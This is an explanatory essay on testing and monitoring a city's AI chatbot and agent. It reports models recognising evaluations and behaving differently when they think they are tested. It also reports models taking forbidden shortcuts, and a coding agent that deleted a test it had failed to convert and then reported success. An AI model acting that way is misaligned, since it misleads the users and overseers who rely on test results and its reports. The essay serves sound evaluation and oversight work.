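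Managers also reroute work. In an earlier example, the chatbot failed in 0.1% of routine conversations and 5% of difficult ones, and a tenth of all conversations were difficult. If the office shortens its phone hours because the chatbot is doing well, more people with complicated problems will have to use the chatbot. If difficult conversations rise to 30% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 0.59% to 1.57%, and the earlier result is out of date.

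OpenAI's data show that failure rates can change a lot during one deployment. Williams and colleagues compared how much the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour varied while one model was in use with how much they changed when the next model replaced it. For the median kind, the variation within a deployment was larger, but for the kinds that varied most, replacing the model made more difference. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation can't all be due to users. The comparison is good evidence that a rate measured in one month may not hold in another, but it doesn't show how much users learned, and it didn't measure staff checking.

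The city can directly measure changes in how well officers check replies. If a manager plants 20 wrong replies among the real ones each month, officers will find about 18 when they catch 90% of errors and about 12 when they catch 60%. The manager would need to remove any planted replies that officers miss before those replies reach a resident.

### Being tested as a parameter

A test also differs from real use simply because it is a test. If a model can recognise this, then whether a conversation looks like a test is another parameter, and one that most test plans leave out. The concern about this parameter is an argument in three steps:

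1. Models can often tell a test from real use.
2. A model that takes a conversation for a test may behave differently.
3. A laboratory sample may therefore contain no points from real use, however many languages and requests it covers.

Let $f_1$ be the failure rate when a conversation looks like a test to the model, $f_0$ the rate when it doesn't, and $a$ the share of real conversations that look like tests. The failure rate in use is then

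$$F = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

If every laboratory conversation looks like a test, the laboratory measures only $f_1$. Suppose $f_1$ is 1%, $f_0$ is 4% and $a$ is 5%. The laboratory reports 1%, but the true rate in use is 3.85%. Importance sampling can't correct this, because the sample contains no conversations that look real to the model.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it which came from tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests, and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations as tests. In one group of about 10,000 test records, it misclassified only about one as real use. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it flagged were often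 from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They found such signs in 26.8% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 1.2% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

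Newer models seem to consider more often that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model that considered it in every conversation would score just as high. Measuring how well Mythos 5.2 tells tests from use would also require the figure for ordinary conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models as well, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

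Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which the model mistook real people for part of a simulation. The parameter that matters is therefore what the model takes the situation to be, and a tester can't set that simply by running a test or deploying the system.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

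cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model with perfect awareness and perfect invariance would cause testers no trouble. The 96% figure is about awareness only, so the argument's second step needs separate evidence.

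Some of that evidence comes from experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes one in which Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had made the model look safer, although suppressing the patterns might also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

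A much simpler experiment added one sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose a prompt change that earlier work had suggested would be revealing.

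Awareness of being tested doesn't always make models look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in an ordinary job.

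Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them the correct purpose of the test changed the rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose changed it in the opposite direction. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence mentioned both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

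Another possible reason the plain statement had no effect is that the models already suspected a test, in which case telling them so would add little. A tester who adds such a sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model would behave the same way in real use.

Anthropic's own measurements don't make clear how much evaluation awareness changes test results. cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit received a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

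So recognising a test changes some models' behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But the direction of the effect varies, so the city can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to its laboratory failure rate.

The argument's conclusion that a laboratory sample may contain no points from real use is close to the truth for the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues examined, but much less convincing for tests built from real conversations. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, it classified 5.12% of the results as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations from actual use.

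### More realistic tests and staged release

The first remedy is to make tests look more like real use. The city can start from residents' own messages, with their permission, and remove clues that they are tests, such as numbered cases or a resident called "Test User". It can also measure the effect of a clue by giving the chatbot the same cases with and without a statement of what the test measures. It would need about 770 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

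Making tests more realistic may not stop a model from recognizing them. Williams and colleagues' method tests one reply at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps and notice something odd on any of them. A more capable model may also notice smaller clues. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce models' awareness of being tested could hide it without making it less common.

*Staged release* avoids the problem of realism by using real conversations, a few at a time. In the first stage, an officer could read each of 1,000 replies before the resident sees it. If none is wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate, or 30 wrong replies in the next 10,000 conversations. The city could accept that risk if an officer checks those conversations by the next day, and switch to checking weekly samples only after another good result.

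The first stage may attract residents who are comfortable with computers, so the city should invite a mixture of people instead of waiting for volunteers. A short trial also can't show what happens when officers get bored. The city has to decide beforehand what would stop the release, and it shouldn't rely mainly on users' approval the way OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Monitoring after release

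Monitoring can find failures that no test included. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) reviewed 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misreporting success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. The user could have found out only by reading the agent's reasoning or inspecting the files. The housing agent could similarly tell a resident that it had submitted a complete form when one page was missing.

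A small monitoring sample can take a long time to reveal a change. Suppose officers read 50 of the city's roughly 1,900 conversations a week. When the failure rate is 0.59%, they will find about one failure every three or four weeks. If the rate rises to 1.57%, they will find about three every four weeks, which could easily be bad luck. After eight weeks they will have found about six, instead of the usual two or three. That is good evidence of a change, but by then the chatbot will have failed about 240 times. Reading more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong would shorten the delay, provided the officers also keep reading a random sample.

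Companies increasingly use a second model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, because people can't read everything. This works only if the record shows what the agent is doing and why. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. The city should therefore also monitor outcomes that don't depend on the agent's own account, such as whether a referral reached the mailbox and whether the resident got help before the hearing.

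OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring, replayed conversations and deliberate attempts to expose problems. Combining these methods makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Fixed tests can look artificial, but they let the company try dangerous situations without waiting for a user to encounter one.

### Expiry dates and narrower claims

Richard and colleagues recommend treating the decision to use an agent as one that has to be renewed. Where testing can't settle a question, they suggest setting conditions under which the existing evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The city could do it like this:

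| Evidence | When it expires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in sampled conversations | After six months, or when any kind of request doubles its share | Head of the benefits office |
| Test of the handover to staff | When anyone changes the model, the tools or the mailbox | Contractor |
| Share of planted errors that officers catch | After one month | Office manager |
| Accuracy on income rules | When the rules change | Policy officer |

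An expiry date is useful even when the city has other triggers for retesting, because people may not notice that the agent has saved a bad note or that officers have become careless. The periods in the table are guesses, and the city should shorten them if results change quickly. It also has to decide what happens on the expiry date. If the chatbot keeps running as before, the date is only a reminder. The city could instead require officers to check every reply until someone repeats the test.

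The city can also make narrower claims that are easier to support. "The agent is safe" is too broad, but the city can check a claim such as "In 50 repetitions of this request, the agent opened the current rules 47 times" and, if necessary, repeat the check next month. Richard and colleagues think that, if testing methods mature, evidence could support claims about a limited set of uses, the steps an agent takes, the limits that software enforces while the agent runs, and how much its results vary between runs.

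Limits enforced outside the model are especially useful when the model may recognise a test. Suppose the office's software refuses to submit any form without an officer's approval. A tester can replace the model with a simple program that tries every available way to submit a form without approval. If the software blocks every attempt, the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have recognised the test. The test still needs repeating when the software changes, and it doesn't show that the forms are correct or that the officer reads them before approving.
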